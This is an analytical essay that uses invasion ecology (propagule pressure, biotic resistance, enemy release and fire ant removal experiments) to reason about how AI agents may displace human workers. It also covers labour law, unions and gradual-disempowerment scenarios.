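An AI system's closest equivalent to an intrinsic growth rate is how fast someone with enough computing power can put more copies of it to work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's own researchers use AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), gives an idea of the scale. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) summarises the figures. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. More than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

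The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Dividing that by 5.7 gives roughly $400 for an agent's eight-hour day. This estimate is crude because the cost is a median while the running time is an average, and because list prices are what customers pay, not what the computing costs OpenAI. The heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. So although an AI system can be copied quickly, running the copies can be expensive.

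The growth-rate mechanism therefore has a counterpart in AI wherever somebody is willing to pay for more copies, and so does its limit. The common aliens in the German experiment grew fast even though they strongly held back their own kind. Copies of an AI system also hold each other back, because they need the same computer chips and the same people to check their work. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop". After the company released a batch of AI-generated mathematics in October 2026, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A thousand extra copies could increase an office's output a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how quickly people can review the work.

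Speed has the same limitation. An agent that writes a program in ten minutes saves little time if the program then waits a week for approval. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, it is still unclear whether the extra machine hours at OpenAI have led to equally large gains in scientific output. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired much more computing power.

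### Retraining

The evidence that introduced plants evolve into better competitors is weak, but that gives little reason to think AI systems won't become more competitive. Natural selection favours whatever traits leave the most offspring in a particular place, and these may include a shorter stem, even if it doesn't make the plant a better competitor. AI developers are trying to make their systems better at paid work, and they can release an improved version within months.

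OpenAI estimates that in March 2026 its agents completed 23% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention. The Rundown AI reports that the figure was 46% by October. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to assign.

Unlike plants, AI systems also help to develop their successors. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that models from the developer Anthropic were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of this acceleration, though it had not run a controlled experiment. The Rundown AI adds that these gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

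That worry is reasonable, and the plant experiments raise a similar one. Plants that grew vigorously alone in a pot did not reliably do better against competitors. An AI system's test score is a little like growth alone in a pot, because tests leave out the colleagues, incomplete instructions and changing customer requests found in an office. But the plants' failure to become better competitors is no evidence that AI systems will also fail to, because developers can collect examples of their mistakes in real offices and train the next version on them.

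### An uneven advantage

The success rate averaged 46% but varied widely by kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computing jobs in which a model learns, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Udinmwen writes in the headline that the agents are good at checks but "stumble on core software engineering".

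These rates do not show that agents are better or worse than people, who also fail at some tasks. But we can use them to estimate when it pays to try an agent first. Suppose a person's time on a task costs w, an agent's attempt costs c, checking the result costs k, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If a person does the task whenever the agent fails, the expected cost is

c + k + (1 − p)w

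If a person redoes the tasks an AI agent fails, using the agent saves money when the attempt and the check together cost less than the agent's success rate multiplied by the cost of having a person do the task. For a task that costs $200 when a person does it, an agent with a 79% success rate saves money if the attempt and the check cost less than $158. At a 25% success rate, they have to cost less than $50. The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure and that a failed attempt does no damage. Both assumptions are more plausible for a monitoring report than for code that millions of users depend on.

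AI's price advantage therefore varies by kind of task, and the cost of checking the work can eliminate it. Where checking is cheap, an agent can be worth using even if it usually fails.

Agents also need more help as tasks get longer. Over the six months that eWeek describes, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. Agents did little high-level planning and spent most of their effort carrying out plans, through work such as coding, evaluations and troubleshooting. In those tasks, the agent may have taken over most of the researcher's hours, but it has not taken over the whole job.

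Breadth probably distinguishes AI systems from earlier machines more than any other trait. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes employees using the company's coding agent, Codex, for tasks outside their job descriptions. Non-technical staff use it for automation, data work and debugging. In May 2026, more than 70% of users gave Codex a task that would take a person over an hour. A data analyst may therefore face competition from a marketing colleague who uses Codex, as well as from an AI system working alone.

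In Hong Kong, the fire ant dominated the food but could not stand the heat, so the resident ants got the hot baits. People might likewise keep the tasks that AI does badly, such as writing serving code at present. But they would keep them only while no available AI system could do them. A company can use one system for monitoring and a different one for programming, whereas fire ants can't use another species to collect food in the heat. Developers can also work on a known weakness, so people may not have long to rely on these tasks.

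### Which work resembles the rare native?

Rare native species lost to common alien species because the natives multiplied slowly. The human counterpart is therefore an occupation that cannot add people quickly, whether or not the job is unusual. Its work must also be something an AI system can do and somebody can easily check.

AI systems could take a growing share of medical scan reading if they match radiologists and hospitals can verify the results cheaply. If the number of scans doubled, a hospital could buy more AI capacity long before it could train more radiologists. Radiologists might keep all their existing work and still see their share of the total fall by half.

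The common natives could compete because they also grew quickly. The closest human equivalent is work that people can learn fast and do well in many settings, so that employers can soon find more workers when they need them. Being numerous is not enough to protect workers, however. Call centres can also recruit quickly, but if an AI system handles the same calls for a tenth of the price, the difference in cost may matter far more than the difference in growth. A waiter's job may survive an office AI system because the work is different, since the system can't carry plates.

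Researchers who decide what to investigate are a harder case because they resemble rare native species in taking years to train, but have so far had better judgement than the agents. In interviews that The Rundown AI describes, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with a sample of the ideas behind the company's model GPT-6 Astra. For a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. One researcher expressed "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

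## What lets a newcomer get established?

The same species can establish in one place and die out in another, so its traits can't fully explain the outcome. The number of individuals that arrive also matters. Ecologists call this number propagule pressure and total it over all introductions, so ten releases of ten birds count the same as one release of a hundred.

Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, pooled 56 studies that compared the number of individuals introduced with whether the population established. Larger introductions succeeded more often, with a mean effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44 (Fisher's z = 0.47). The effect was about as strong in global surveys as in local experiments, and as strong when researchers had no counts of individuals and used a substitute, such as the number of nineteenth-century plant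 catalogues that sold a species.

Eleven of the studies were experiments with usable raw data. Researchers started many populations with different numbers of founders, waited for more than one generation, and counted the surviving populations. A tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by 11.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance of establishing is odds of 0.25. If ten founders had that chance, a hundred would have odds of 2.8, or a 74% chance, and a thousand would have a 97% chance. In the experiments too, most of the gain came between 10 and 100 founders.

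### Why small populations fail

*The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* (Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, 2020) attributes the failure of small populations to environmental, demographic and genetic accidents, and to Allee effects. A cold week or a run of male chicks can wipe out ten birds but would hardly affect a thousand. An Allee effect is a disadvantage that comes from being few, such as difficulty in finding a mate. An Allee effect also produces the critical population size in Crawley and Tanaka's model of AI agents that recruit other agents.

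A simple calculation shows how numbers protect against accidents. Suppose each founder has a 3% chance of leaving a lasting line of descendants, whatever happens to the others. The chance that at least one of N founders succeeds is then

1 − 0.97^N

This comes to 26% for ten founders and 95% for a hundred. But if the place is so unsuitable that each founder's chance is zero, no number of founders is enough. Blackburn and colleagues say that release in unfavourable places was a major cause of failure among introduced birds.

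Blackburn and colleagues were responding to Moulton and Cropper, who had looked at records of 832 bird introductions and found no sign that the number of birds released mattered. One of their analyses covered only releases of 2 to 10 birds, a range in which success is low throughout. Using all the records, Blackburn and colleagues found a clear effect, which grew stronger when they allowed for differences between bird families and locations. The effect was still much weaker than in the experiments. Their estimate implies that releasing ten times as many birds multiplied the odds of establishment by about 2.6. The number released accounted for 12.5% of the variation in outcomes on its own, and for 48% together with bird family and location.

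Moulton and Cropper also worried that people might have sent more birds to places where the first ones had done well, so that success led to the large numbers rather than the other way around. Blackburn and colleagues reply that early success did not consistently lead to more releases, and that the number of birds also mattered when they were all released at once.

### Trials of AI as introductions

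The closest AI equivalent of an introduction is a trial, in which an organisation gives an AI system some work for a limited time. A trial can fail for reasons that have little to do with the system's quality. The manager who wanted the trial may leave, or the system may make an embarrassing mistake in its first week. If hundreds of firms run trials, such accidents are unlikely to end all of them. Trials are also cheap for the firms because a developer can offer the same system to a thousand customers at once, and a developer with rich investors can afford to keep trying after many refusals.

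The propagule mechanism therefore has a counterpart here, but the 3% calculation needs two changes. First, it treats each founder's fate as independent, whereas trials of one AI model share that model's flaws. If the model invents court cases, it will do so in every law firm that tries it, and all the trials may fail together. Second, it keeps the chance of success fixed. Bird deaths don't improve the next shipment, but a developer can learn from a failed trial and offer something better next year.

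The worry about cause and effect is also more serious for AI than for birds. Companies buy more of whatever worked last time, so the number of AI systems in an industry is partly a result of their success there. We can't tell from a rising count how much of that success came from persistence.

The number of arrivals mattered in a simulation that Vedder, Leidinger and Sarmento Cabral (2021) describe in *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success*. They let native plants settle on a virtual island for 500 years. For the next thousand years, either one or ten alien plants arrived annually, drawn at random from a pool of 100 species. Over 480 runs, more than 2.6 million alien plants reached the islands, but only 28 species spread beyond the point of entry. Almost four times as many species spread with ten arrivals a year as with one. The species that spread resembled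 the natives in most traits more than the unsuccessful aliens did, but they were larger than the natives and dispersed further.

The failure of nearly all the alien species did little to protect the natives, because one success was enough to start an invasion. Workers are in a similar position when employers try many AI products. Even if most of the products disappoint and many of the companies selling them go bankrupt, a role is still at risk if one product works and other employers adopt it.

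Widespread use doesn't prove that an AI system has become established. If a developer sells the system below cost, its use may depend on continued funding from investors, much as a population in poor habitat may depend on new arrivals. We could test this by asking how many customers would renew at a price that covered the system's costs.

Cassey and colleagues advise governments to cut releases of alien species to single figures, because even a few dozen individuals may be enough to establish a population. If the same is true of AI trials, cutting them from a thousand to a hundred would achieve little. Keeping AI out of a role would then require preventing nearly all trials, which is easier to imagine for sentencing criminals than for answering customers' emails.

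### What residents can do

Biotic resistance is the reduction in a newcomer's success caused by the resident community. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (Sheppard, Brian and colleagues, 2026) combined 240 experimental studies of this effect in plants. Most compared alien plants grown with and without a source of resistance, such as native neighbours or grazing animals. The paper included competition experiments only if the native plants were there first.

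Alien species did worse where they faced resistance, by 0.77 standard deviations on average. Competition from native plants had the strongest effect, followed by herbivores and other enemies above ground. Communities with more species also resisted better. Enemies in the soil had no consistent effect, possibly because experiments with live soil usually mix harmful microbes with helpful ones.

Resistance mostly stunted the aliens without killing them. Competition reduced their survival less than their growth, reproduction or population growth, and even the most suppressive native communities often failed to exclude them completely. Resistance was also weaker in longer experiments. The average leaves out any help aliens get from natives, because Sheppard and colleagues excluded studies of pollinators, seed dispersers and other partners.

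Among people, the competition would come from workers who do a job well enough that employers and customers keep choosing them. Unions, courts and regulators are more like herbivores, because they make AI harder or more expensive to use.

Liability, for example, changes the earlier calculation of when an AI agent saves money. With a 79% success rate, the agent saved money on a $200 task if the attempt and the check together cost less than $158, assuming the check caught every failure. If the agent instead makes one more undetected mistake per thousand tasks than a person would, and each costs the employer $50,000 in damages, that adds an expected $50 per task and lowers the limit to $108. If the courts made the customer bear the loss, the employer's limit would return to $158, although the agent would be no safer.

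Licensing can limit AI the way competition can stunt an alien species without killing it. If the law requires a licensed doctor to sign every scan report, an AI system can still draft the reports, and a hospital may need fewer doctors to sign them than it once needed to write them. The licence keeps AI from replacing the profession entirely, but many of its members may still lose their work.

Unions can bargain over how employers use AI, and they can strike. *Why do we need social singularity?* mentions strikes in creative industries for protective rules on AI, and says that many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once AI can do their members' work. Both views could be right at different times. A strike by translators is a serious threat while a publisher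 still needs them, so a union that waits for the first redundancies may already have lost most of its power.

Customers may resist AI or help it get established. Some people will pay extra for a human therapist, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that many people can't get enough patience and affection from other people, while an AI system can supply both at any hour. Customers who prefer the AI help it spread, much as native bees help an alien plant spread by pollinating its flowers.

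Among plants, weak barriers to newcomers seldom reinforced each other. In 65 tests that combined two kinds of resistance, the joint effect was usually the sum of the separate ones, and it was clearly greater in only three. Barriers in human societies may be more closely linked, since a union can campaign for a licensing law that in turn strengthens the union. An employer who breaks the union may therefore face a weaker law later.

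### Resistance over time

The alien species in Sheppard and colleagues' analysis had been in their new regions for 6 to 523 years. Resistance was lower against species that had been there longer, up to about 200 years, and rose again beyond that point. The evidence for this curve is borderline (p = 0.051 for the bend), and it comes from comparing species that arrived at different times rather than following one species for centuries.

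Sheppard and colleagues also built a mathematical model that produces a similar dip and recovery. It has 30 types of invader, which differ in growth rate, and 30 types of native enemy, which differ in how fast they attack. The fastest-growing invaders take over first. The enemies that attack them most effectively then become more common, because they have the most to eat, and resistance returns. It returns sooner when the native enemies vary more at the start.

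Animals can also learn within a lifetime. Sheppard and colleagues give the example of Mediterranean fish that have learned to eat an invasive alga.

The idea of a race between the two sides also applies to AI, though the figure of 200 years doesn't, since a parliament can change the law in months and a plant community may need many generations to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues write that societies develop "cultural antibodies" to new technologies, as they slowly did with spam and social media addiction, and they fear that AI will change too fast for this. For example, a rule written for one year's AI systems may miss problems that the next year's systems create.

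Variation could help people as it helps the natives in the model. *Why do we need social singularity?* predicts that countries will keep regulating AI differently because their institutions have different histories. If one country finds a rule that protects workers at a tolerable cost, others can copy it. In the model, though, natives that resist successfully spread because resistance feeds them. If a country's rules protect its workers but slow its growth, few others might copy them.

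### Leaving enemies behind

According to the enemy release hypothesis, a newcomer succeeds partly because it has left its old predators, parasites and diseases behind. Cheatgrass, an Asian grass that has invaded the American West, is a clear example. In field experiments described in *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions*, a 2026 review, seed-eating rodents reduced cheatgrass seedling establishment by nearly 60% in western Asia but had no such effect in the Great Basin Desert.

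In *The great escape*, Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern in 16 European plant species that now also grow in Australia. They visited five sites in Europe and seven in Australia and estimated the damage to about 11,600 leaves. Plants in Europe had lost 6.55 times as much leaf to herbivores as those in Australia. All 16 species tended in this direction, though the difference was statistically significant in only half.

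But suffering less from enemies than it did at home doesn't give a plant an advantage over its new neighbours, which may suffer just as little. *Machine learning with the hierarchy‐of‐hypotheses (HoH) approach discovers novel pattern* sorted 248 tests of enemy release into 105 that supported it, 101 that cast doubt on it and 42 with inconsistent results. Only the tests that compared a species at home and abroad tended to support the hypothesis. Those that compared aliens with natives, the comparison that matters for displacement, more often cast doubt on it.

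Release may also be temporary. *When the novelty wears off* (Dickie, Allen and Waller, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which release lasted as little as 50 years. Xirocostas and colleagues found no link between release and time since introduction, but they studied only 16 species and could easily have missed one.

Dickie and colleagues argue that an invader's new enemies can even help it. In their model, two plants share an enemy but don't compete with each other. The native coexists with the enemy until a faster-growing invader arrives and gives the enemy more food. The enemy population then grows and eats more of both plants. The native can't replace its losses as quickly as the invader can, so its numbers collapse.

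### Do rules burden people more than AI?

The nearest AI counterpart to a species' release from its old enemies is a legal advantage over human workers. Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that the law makes people expensive to employ, listing minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems "operate in a regulatory vacuum" with few equivalent costs. The parallel isn't literal, because AI systems have no native range in which regulators used to hold them back.

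AI regulation varies by country, so "vacuum" is too strong a word. *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, contrasts the European Union's AI law of 2024 and China's binding rules of 2023 with a largely voluntary approach in the United States. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants in Paris therefore has obligations that it might not have in Texas.

The claim about labour costs is stronger, because rules about what an AI system may do are different from taxes on employing it. A clerk who earns $40,000 a year costs an employer $48,000 if social contributions add 20%. An AI system that does the same work for $45,000 is cheaper only because of those contributions. Without them, the clerk would cost $5,000 less. An AI safety law could narrow the gap by making the system more expensive to run, but only as a side effect, and perhaps not by enough.

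Heavy regulation of labour doesn't always disadvantage workers, however. A minimum wage makes a person more expensive to employ, but a professional licence keeps out unlicensed competitors, including AI systems. Rules against unfair dismissal make it harder to replace a worker who already has a job, but an employer who fears being unable to dismiss anyone may give the next vacancy to an AI system. So we can't tell which side the law favours by comparing the amount of labour law with the amount of AI law. We would have to look at how the rules affect the cost of filling each role and who may perform it.

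New rules on AI could also harm people in the way that shared enemies harm native plants. Suppose AI-written insurance claims lead to more fraud, and a regulator responds by requiring a longer written justification for every decision. An AI system could produce the justification in seconds, but a human claims handler might need an extra half-hour. The rule would make the human handler less competitive even though it applied equally to both. A rule that a named person must take responsibility for each decision would make the human handler more competitive.

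### Resisting what has not yet arrived

Unlike native plants, people can resist a newcomer before it arrives, for example by passing laws against a technology that nobody has built. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises scenarios of gradual AI risk for paying too little attention to such resistance. It mainly targets the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and one by Kasirzadeh (2025), in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. It argues that society in both scenarios slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. It also says that Kulveit and colleagues discuss open conflict only in passing and assume security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution.

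The critique's historical examples are of people fighting machinery. The Luddites, English textile workers, attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. People are already resisting AI in milder ways, including hunger strikes and attempts to corrupt the data that developers train models on. These examples make a smooth, unopposed transition hard to believe. They are weaker evidence that resistance will succeed because, by the critique's own account, the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

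Opponents of AI might also face organised opposition. The critique imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the AI industry, and an opposing bloc of people who have lost work or autonomy to it.

Kulveit and colleagues have a reply to this argument: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." Imagine two accountancy firms that both use AI to prepare tax returns, pay people to check every one, and charge $300 per return. If one firm drops the human check and charges $250, it will take the other's customers unless they value the check at more than $50. The second firm then has to drop the check too or shrink. Competition can weaken resistance among firms because the one that resists pays the cost alone, whereas among plants it can strengthen resistance because natives that cope well with an invader leave more offspring.

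This reply is strong when a single firm resists, but a law requiring both accounting firms to keep the check would remove the advantage of dropping it. Such a law might not last if companies that profit from AI lobby against it, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Foreign firms not bound by the law could also undercut both firms. But some institutions, such as courts, have no direct rival. A court that insists on human judges doesn't lose its cases to a cheaper court, so competition would weaken its resistance more slowly, if at all.

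Foresight could make these laws possible early enough to matter. The critique uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development or use. This could happen before the technology exists, so predicting disempowerment could help prevent it. Acting early is also easier than reversing a choice once firms have reorganised around it. Britain chose between incompatible railway gauges with an Act of Parliament in 1846, and every new mile of track made that choice more expensive to undo.

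Human resistance does seem different in kind from that of plants in this respect. Native plants can become better competitors, but unlike people, they can't agree to change the terms of the competition before the newcomer arrives. Foresight alone isn't enough, though. Both accountants can see where price-cutting will lead and still drop the check, because each would lose customers by being the only one to keep it. Developers can also see ahead, and can start lobbying before most workers know that their roles are at risk.

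The critique doesn't predict which side would win. It acknowledges that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt. The timing of a revolt would matter greatly, because a general strike puts little pressure on employers and governments that can already manage without the strikers.

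## Does the newcomer cause the decline?

Native species are often scarce where an introduced species is common. The newcomer may have pushed them out, or something else, such as ploughing, may have removed them and left room for the newcomer to spread. Ecologists call a newcomer a driver if it causes the native species' decline, and a passenger if it only benefits from a decline with another cause.

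The same doubt can arise about AI. If a bank closes half its branches to save rent and adds a chatbot to its website a year later, the chatbot did not put the cashiers out of work, even if it now answers the questions customers used to ask them.

One way to test whether the newcomer caused the decline is to remove it and see whether the residents recover. According to *Testing effects of invasive fire ants and disturbance on ant communities* (Roeder, Penuela Useche and colleagues, 2021), native species should become more numerous and more varied if the newcomer was a driver of the decline, but should change little if it was a passenger. The paper also describes a mixed case, "interacting drivers", in which both the newcomer and a disturbance do harm. A disturbance is an event that removes residents or frees resources, such as ploughing a field or reorganising a firm. In this case, removing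 the newcomer brings back only some of the natives.

### The fire ant experiments

The red imported fire ant, the species that monopolised baits in Hong Kong, reached Alabama in about 1935 and spread across the southeastern United States. It is most common in pastures and along roads, where native ants are scarce, and for decades many biologists believed it had driven them out. King and Tschinkel (2006) tested this belief in *Experimental evidence that the introduced fire ant, Solenopsis invicta, does not competitively suppress*.

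Researchers marked out ten plots, each 40 metres square, in a pasture near Tallahassee, Florida. For two years they repeatedly killed the fire ant colonies in five of the plots by pouring hot water into the nests. They didn't use poison because it would have killed other ants too. The number of large colonies fell by 93%, and the number of fire ants caught in traps fell by 60%. Other ants did not increase in number or variety.

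Two years may have been long enough to see a response, since one of the other species had multiplied its nests more than sixfold in that time elsewhere in the region. A more serious limitation than the experiment's length is that six other introduced species made up 89% of the remaining ants. The experiment therefore mostly showed that removing one newcomer did not help other newcomers, and few natives were left to respond. King and Tschinkel point out that surveys from before the fire ants arrived found a similar mix of ants on disturbed land, with most natives already rare.

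In their next experiment, King and Tschinkel put fire ants where there had been hardly any. They mowed some plots in Florida's Apalachicola National Forest, ploughed others and left the rest undisturbed. To each kind of plot they added mature fire ant colonies, soil without ants, or nothing. They repeated these nine treatments at five sites and followed the plots for three years. In the final year, traps in the plots with added colonies caught an average of 24 fire ants each, compared with 1.5 in the other plots (Tschinkel and King, 2013, *The Role of Habitat in the Persistence of Fire Ant Populations*).

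Ploughing and fire ants both harmed the native ants. Stuble, Chick and colleagues (2013), in *Fire ants are drivers of biodiversity loss*, estimated the losses from the published graphs. Between 2004 and 2006, undisturbed plots with added fire ants went from about 29 native species to 24 (a loss of roughly 18%), and disturbed plots without added fire ants went from about 27 to 23 (roughly 16%). King and Tschinkel (2008) report in *Fire ants and native ants, Part 2* that ploughing and fire ants together did more harm than either did alone. Ploughing reduced the ant fauna as a whole, although several species increased, while fire ants reduced only some of the native species.

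Yet fire ants became numerous in the undisturbed plots only because the researchers put them there. In *Fire ants (Solenopsis invicta) and native ants, Part 1* (2008), Tschinkel and King report that new colonies appeared at high rates in the ploughed plots but not in the mown or undisturbed ones. The researchers had to keep adding colonies to the undisturbed plots, about 65 to the average plot over three years. Roughly half of these probably had no queen, and only about ten colonies were left in 2006.

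### Can fire ants do harm, or do they?

Stuble and colleagues conclude that fire ants can be drivers, because adding them to intact forest eliminated about as many species as ploughing it. King and Tschinkel (2013), in *Fire ants are not drivers of biodiversity change*, reply that the loss occurred only because they had planted hundreds of mature colonies in a habitat that fire ants "neither recruit into nor persist in on their own". The forest has 1,600 km of maintained roadside, where fire ant colonies have been releasing queens for almost fifty years. No part of the study area is more than about 4 km from a road, and a queen can fly 5 km. Despite this steady supply of queens, the undisturbed forest has very few fire ants.

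The data are compatible with both positions because the positions answer different questions. Where fire ants are numerous, they can reduce native ants, but in this forest they rarely become numerous unless somebody disturbs the soil. An explanation of the actual decline has to start from what fire ants do without that disturbance, so ploughing was the main cause here. King and Tschinkel accept, however, that fire ants may have permanently displaced two closely related native species.

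Stuble and colleagues also object, more convincingly, that fire ants have lived in the region for decades and may have thinned out the native ants that would otherwise recolonise a cleared plot. If so, removing fire ants from a few small plots would bring no recovery even if they had caused the loss. King and Tschinkel answer that sites without fire ants are widespread nearby, and that the regional list of species has changed little since before the invasion. That is a good answer for north Florida, but the objection applies to removal experiments in general. Recovery after a removal is strong evidence that the newcomer was suppressing the residents, but a lack of recovery may mean either that the newcomer did not cause the decline or that the damage lasted after it was removed.

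Two later experiments did not settle the matter. For *Experimental evidence for weak effects of fire ants* (2013), King and Tschinkel chose an ideal test site, a savanna that fire ants had invaded without any ploughing. But the hot water did not soak into the clay soil, and the removals barely reduced the fire ants. Roeder and colleagues used poison in a South Carolina pine forest. Treated plots had 42% fewer fire ants in traps and 95% fewer at baits, but they also had 42% fewer other ant species, perhaps because the poison had killed those ants too. Roeder and colleagues favour the mixed model because some species partly recovered, though they concede that the poison complicates the result.

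An experiment that removed AI could go wrong in the same way. If a hospital switched off all its automated tools at once, including the dictation and search software its doctors depend on, the doctors might get less done, but that would not show that AI had been harmless to their jobs.

### Newcomers that need no plough

Argentine ants seem to be a different case. Stuble and colleagues cite several studies in which these ants spread into undisturbed sites, and *Odorous House Ants (Tapinoma sessile) as Back-Seat Drivers* (Salyer, Bennett and Buczkowski, 2014) describes Argentine ants as primary drivers of ecological change. The evidence is weaker than that description suggests. King and Tschinkel complain that studies blaming introduced ants often describe a site's history poorly, and that hardly anyone has tested the claim by experiment.

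Salyer and colleagues studied the odorous house ant, which may be a passenger first and a driver later. The ant is native to North America and lives in small colonies in woodland, but its colonies in cities can contain millions of ants. The researchers searched 180 small plots in Indiana, half with the ant and half without.

| Habitat | Other ant species without the odorous house ant | Other ant species with it |
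|---|---|---|
| Natural | 27 | 25 |
| Semi-natural | 29 | 27 |
| Urban | 18 | 7 |

The ant made almost no difference in natural habitat. In the city, which already had fewer species, places with the ant had eleven fewer still, and 36 nests of other ants instead of 178. Salyer and colleagues call it a "back-seat driver" because urbanisation appears to free it from some constraint, and it then does damage of its own. But the study was a survey, and the ant may instead have settled in places that other species already avoided.

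### What happens when the ground recovers

If fire ants depend on disturbance, they should decline as its effects fade. In 1985, Tschinkel found 29 fire ant colonies along 1.6 km of survey lines in a young pine plantation where planting had churned up the soil. By 2012 the ground cover had mostly grown back, and a survey of the same lines found ten colonies, half of them beside vehicle tracks. Along a nearby dirt road that workers still graded occasionally, the number of colonies hardly changed, going from 27 to 29.

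The colonies planted in the forest experiment also dwindled. Six years after the last additions, the average had fallen from 10.6 colonies per plot to 2.3, about the same as in plots that had never received any. Tschinkel and King think colonies in recovered habitat die without replacement. The one exception was a plot that had no detectable fire ants in 2006 but 26 mounds in 2012. Most of the mounds the researchers checked there had several queens. Such colonies reproduce by splitting, so a new queen does not have to start alone.

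Shimoji, Suwabe and colleagues (2022), in *Resilience of native ant community against invasion of exotic ants*, found a similar pattern on the Japanese island of Okinawa. Introduced ants were common beside forest roads that were 5 or 15 years old. Beside 25-year-old roads, where the ground had become cooler and moister again, they were scarce except at the very edge. The study compared only two roads of each age, so other differences between the sites could explain part of the result.

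### Do newcomers help one another?

A newcomer could also change a place in ways that help other newcomers. This is the invasional meltdown hypothesis, the best supported of the six that Jeschke and colleagues reviewed, but a much larger body of evidence now suggests meltdown is unusual among plants.

He, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral interactions among non‐native plants are common*, surveyed 3,039 plots in central China and found two or more non-native plant species growing together in 40% of them. They then pooled 4,415 observations from 122 experiments around the world to compare how non-native plants did with and without other non-native species. On average, plants did 18% worse alongside another non-native species. Of the interactions, 70% were neutral, 18% competitive and 12% helpful. Some of the neutral results may be weak effects that the experiments were too small to detect.

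Non-native plants can turn up together without helping each other, just because they all grow well on roadsides. Similarly, AI arrived in banking, journalism and government within the same few years, but this does not show that its use in one speeds up its use in the others, because cheaper and better models would produce the same pattern.

But interactions between non-native species varied around this average. He and colleagues found that they shifted from competition towards help as more of these species grew together, and where competition with natives was stronger. A likely reason is that a newcomer that suppresses a native plant helps every other newcomer competing with that native. Something similar could plausibly happen with AI. If newspapers replace their reporters with AI, fewer people are left to investigate how a ministry uses AI to decide asylum claims.

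Kulveit and colleagues claim something broader, namely that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other. Corporate lobbying is one such link, and changes in culture, which alter how people vote and spend, are another. How much this matters depends on the strength of the links. Suppose AI directly costs people d percentage points of influence in each of the three systems, and every point they lose in one system costs them another k points in each of the other two. The total loss L in each system is then

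L = d + 2kL, which gives L = d/(1 − 2k)

A direct loss of 10 points leads to a total loss of 12.5 points if k is 0.1 and 50 points if k is 0.4. If k is 0.5 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Nobody can measure influence this precisely, but the calculation shows that losses can reinforce each other and still stop at a modest level.

The links could also be negative. Workers who lose their jobs may vote for politicians who promise to restrict AI, so an economic loss would lead people to try harder to control the state. If k is −0.1, the 10 points shrink to 8.3. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect positive links, but those reasons don't show whether k is nearer to 0.1 or 0.4. The plant evidence is little help in estimating k, because lobbying has no equivalent among plants. But it is a reason to check whether the links strengthen as AI spreads, instead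 of assuming that weak early links will stay weak.

### A benefits agency

Institutions often change in ways that make automation easier before they adopt any AI. They digitize their records, replace officials' judgement with written rules, and divide jobs into steps that a supervisor can check. Some of these changes reduce people's influence even without AI. For example, an official loses influence when she is forbidden to make exceptions, though not when her files are scanned.

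A hypothetical benefits agency has caseworkers who interview every claimant and can make exceptions in unusual cases. In 2024 the agency replaces the interview with a form of twenty yes-or-no questions and abolishes exceptions. In 2026 it buys an AI system that reads the claimant's documents, fills in the form and issues the decision. A year later, few caseworkers remain, and a claimant whose circumstances do not fit the form cannot persuade anyone to make an exception.

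The caseworkers lost their discretion in 2024, and the AI was a passenger in that loss, at least if the agency had no AI in mind when it wrote the form. The fire ant experiment suggests how to find out whether the AI caused the loss of jobs. We would need to compare offices that made neither change, only introduced the form, only installed the AI, or did both. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of every 100 caseworkers remain in each group.

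| Office | If AI is the driver | If AI is a passenger | If the two interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Form only | 95 | 50 | 85 |
| AI only | 50 | 95 | 90 |
| Form and AI | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Offices that made both changes look the same in every column, so only staff counts from the other offices can reveal the cause. In the last column, the form alone eliminates 15 jobs and the AI alone eliminates 10, but together they eliminate 55, because the AI works well only once the form has simplified the decision.

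Real agencies don't make these changes at random. An office might introduce the form, buy the AI and dismiss staff all because its budget is shrinking, and the effects of the budget cut would then look like effects of the AI in the comparison. An agency could avoid this by drawing lots to decide which offices get which change first.

A court order or a long breakdown that took the AI out of service would provide a removal experiment. If the agency quickly rehired caseworkers, the AI had probably been keeping them out. If it did not, the result would be ambiguous for the reason Stuble and colleagues raised about native ants. The experienced caseworkers might have retired or changed careers, leaving nobody to rehire. If caseworkers did return but had to use the same form, they would have regained their jobs but not their discretion.

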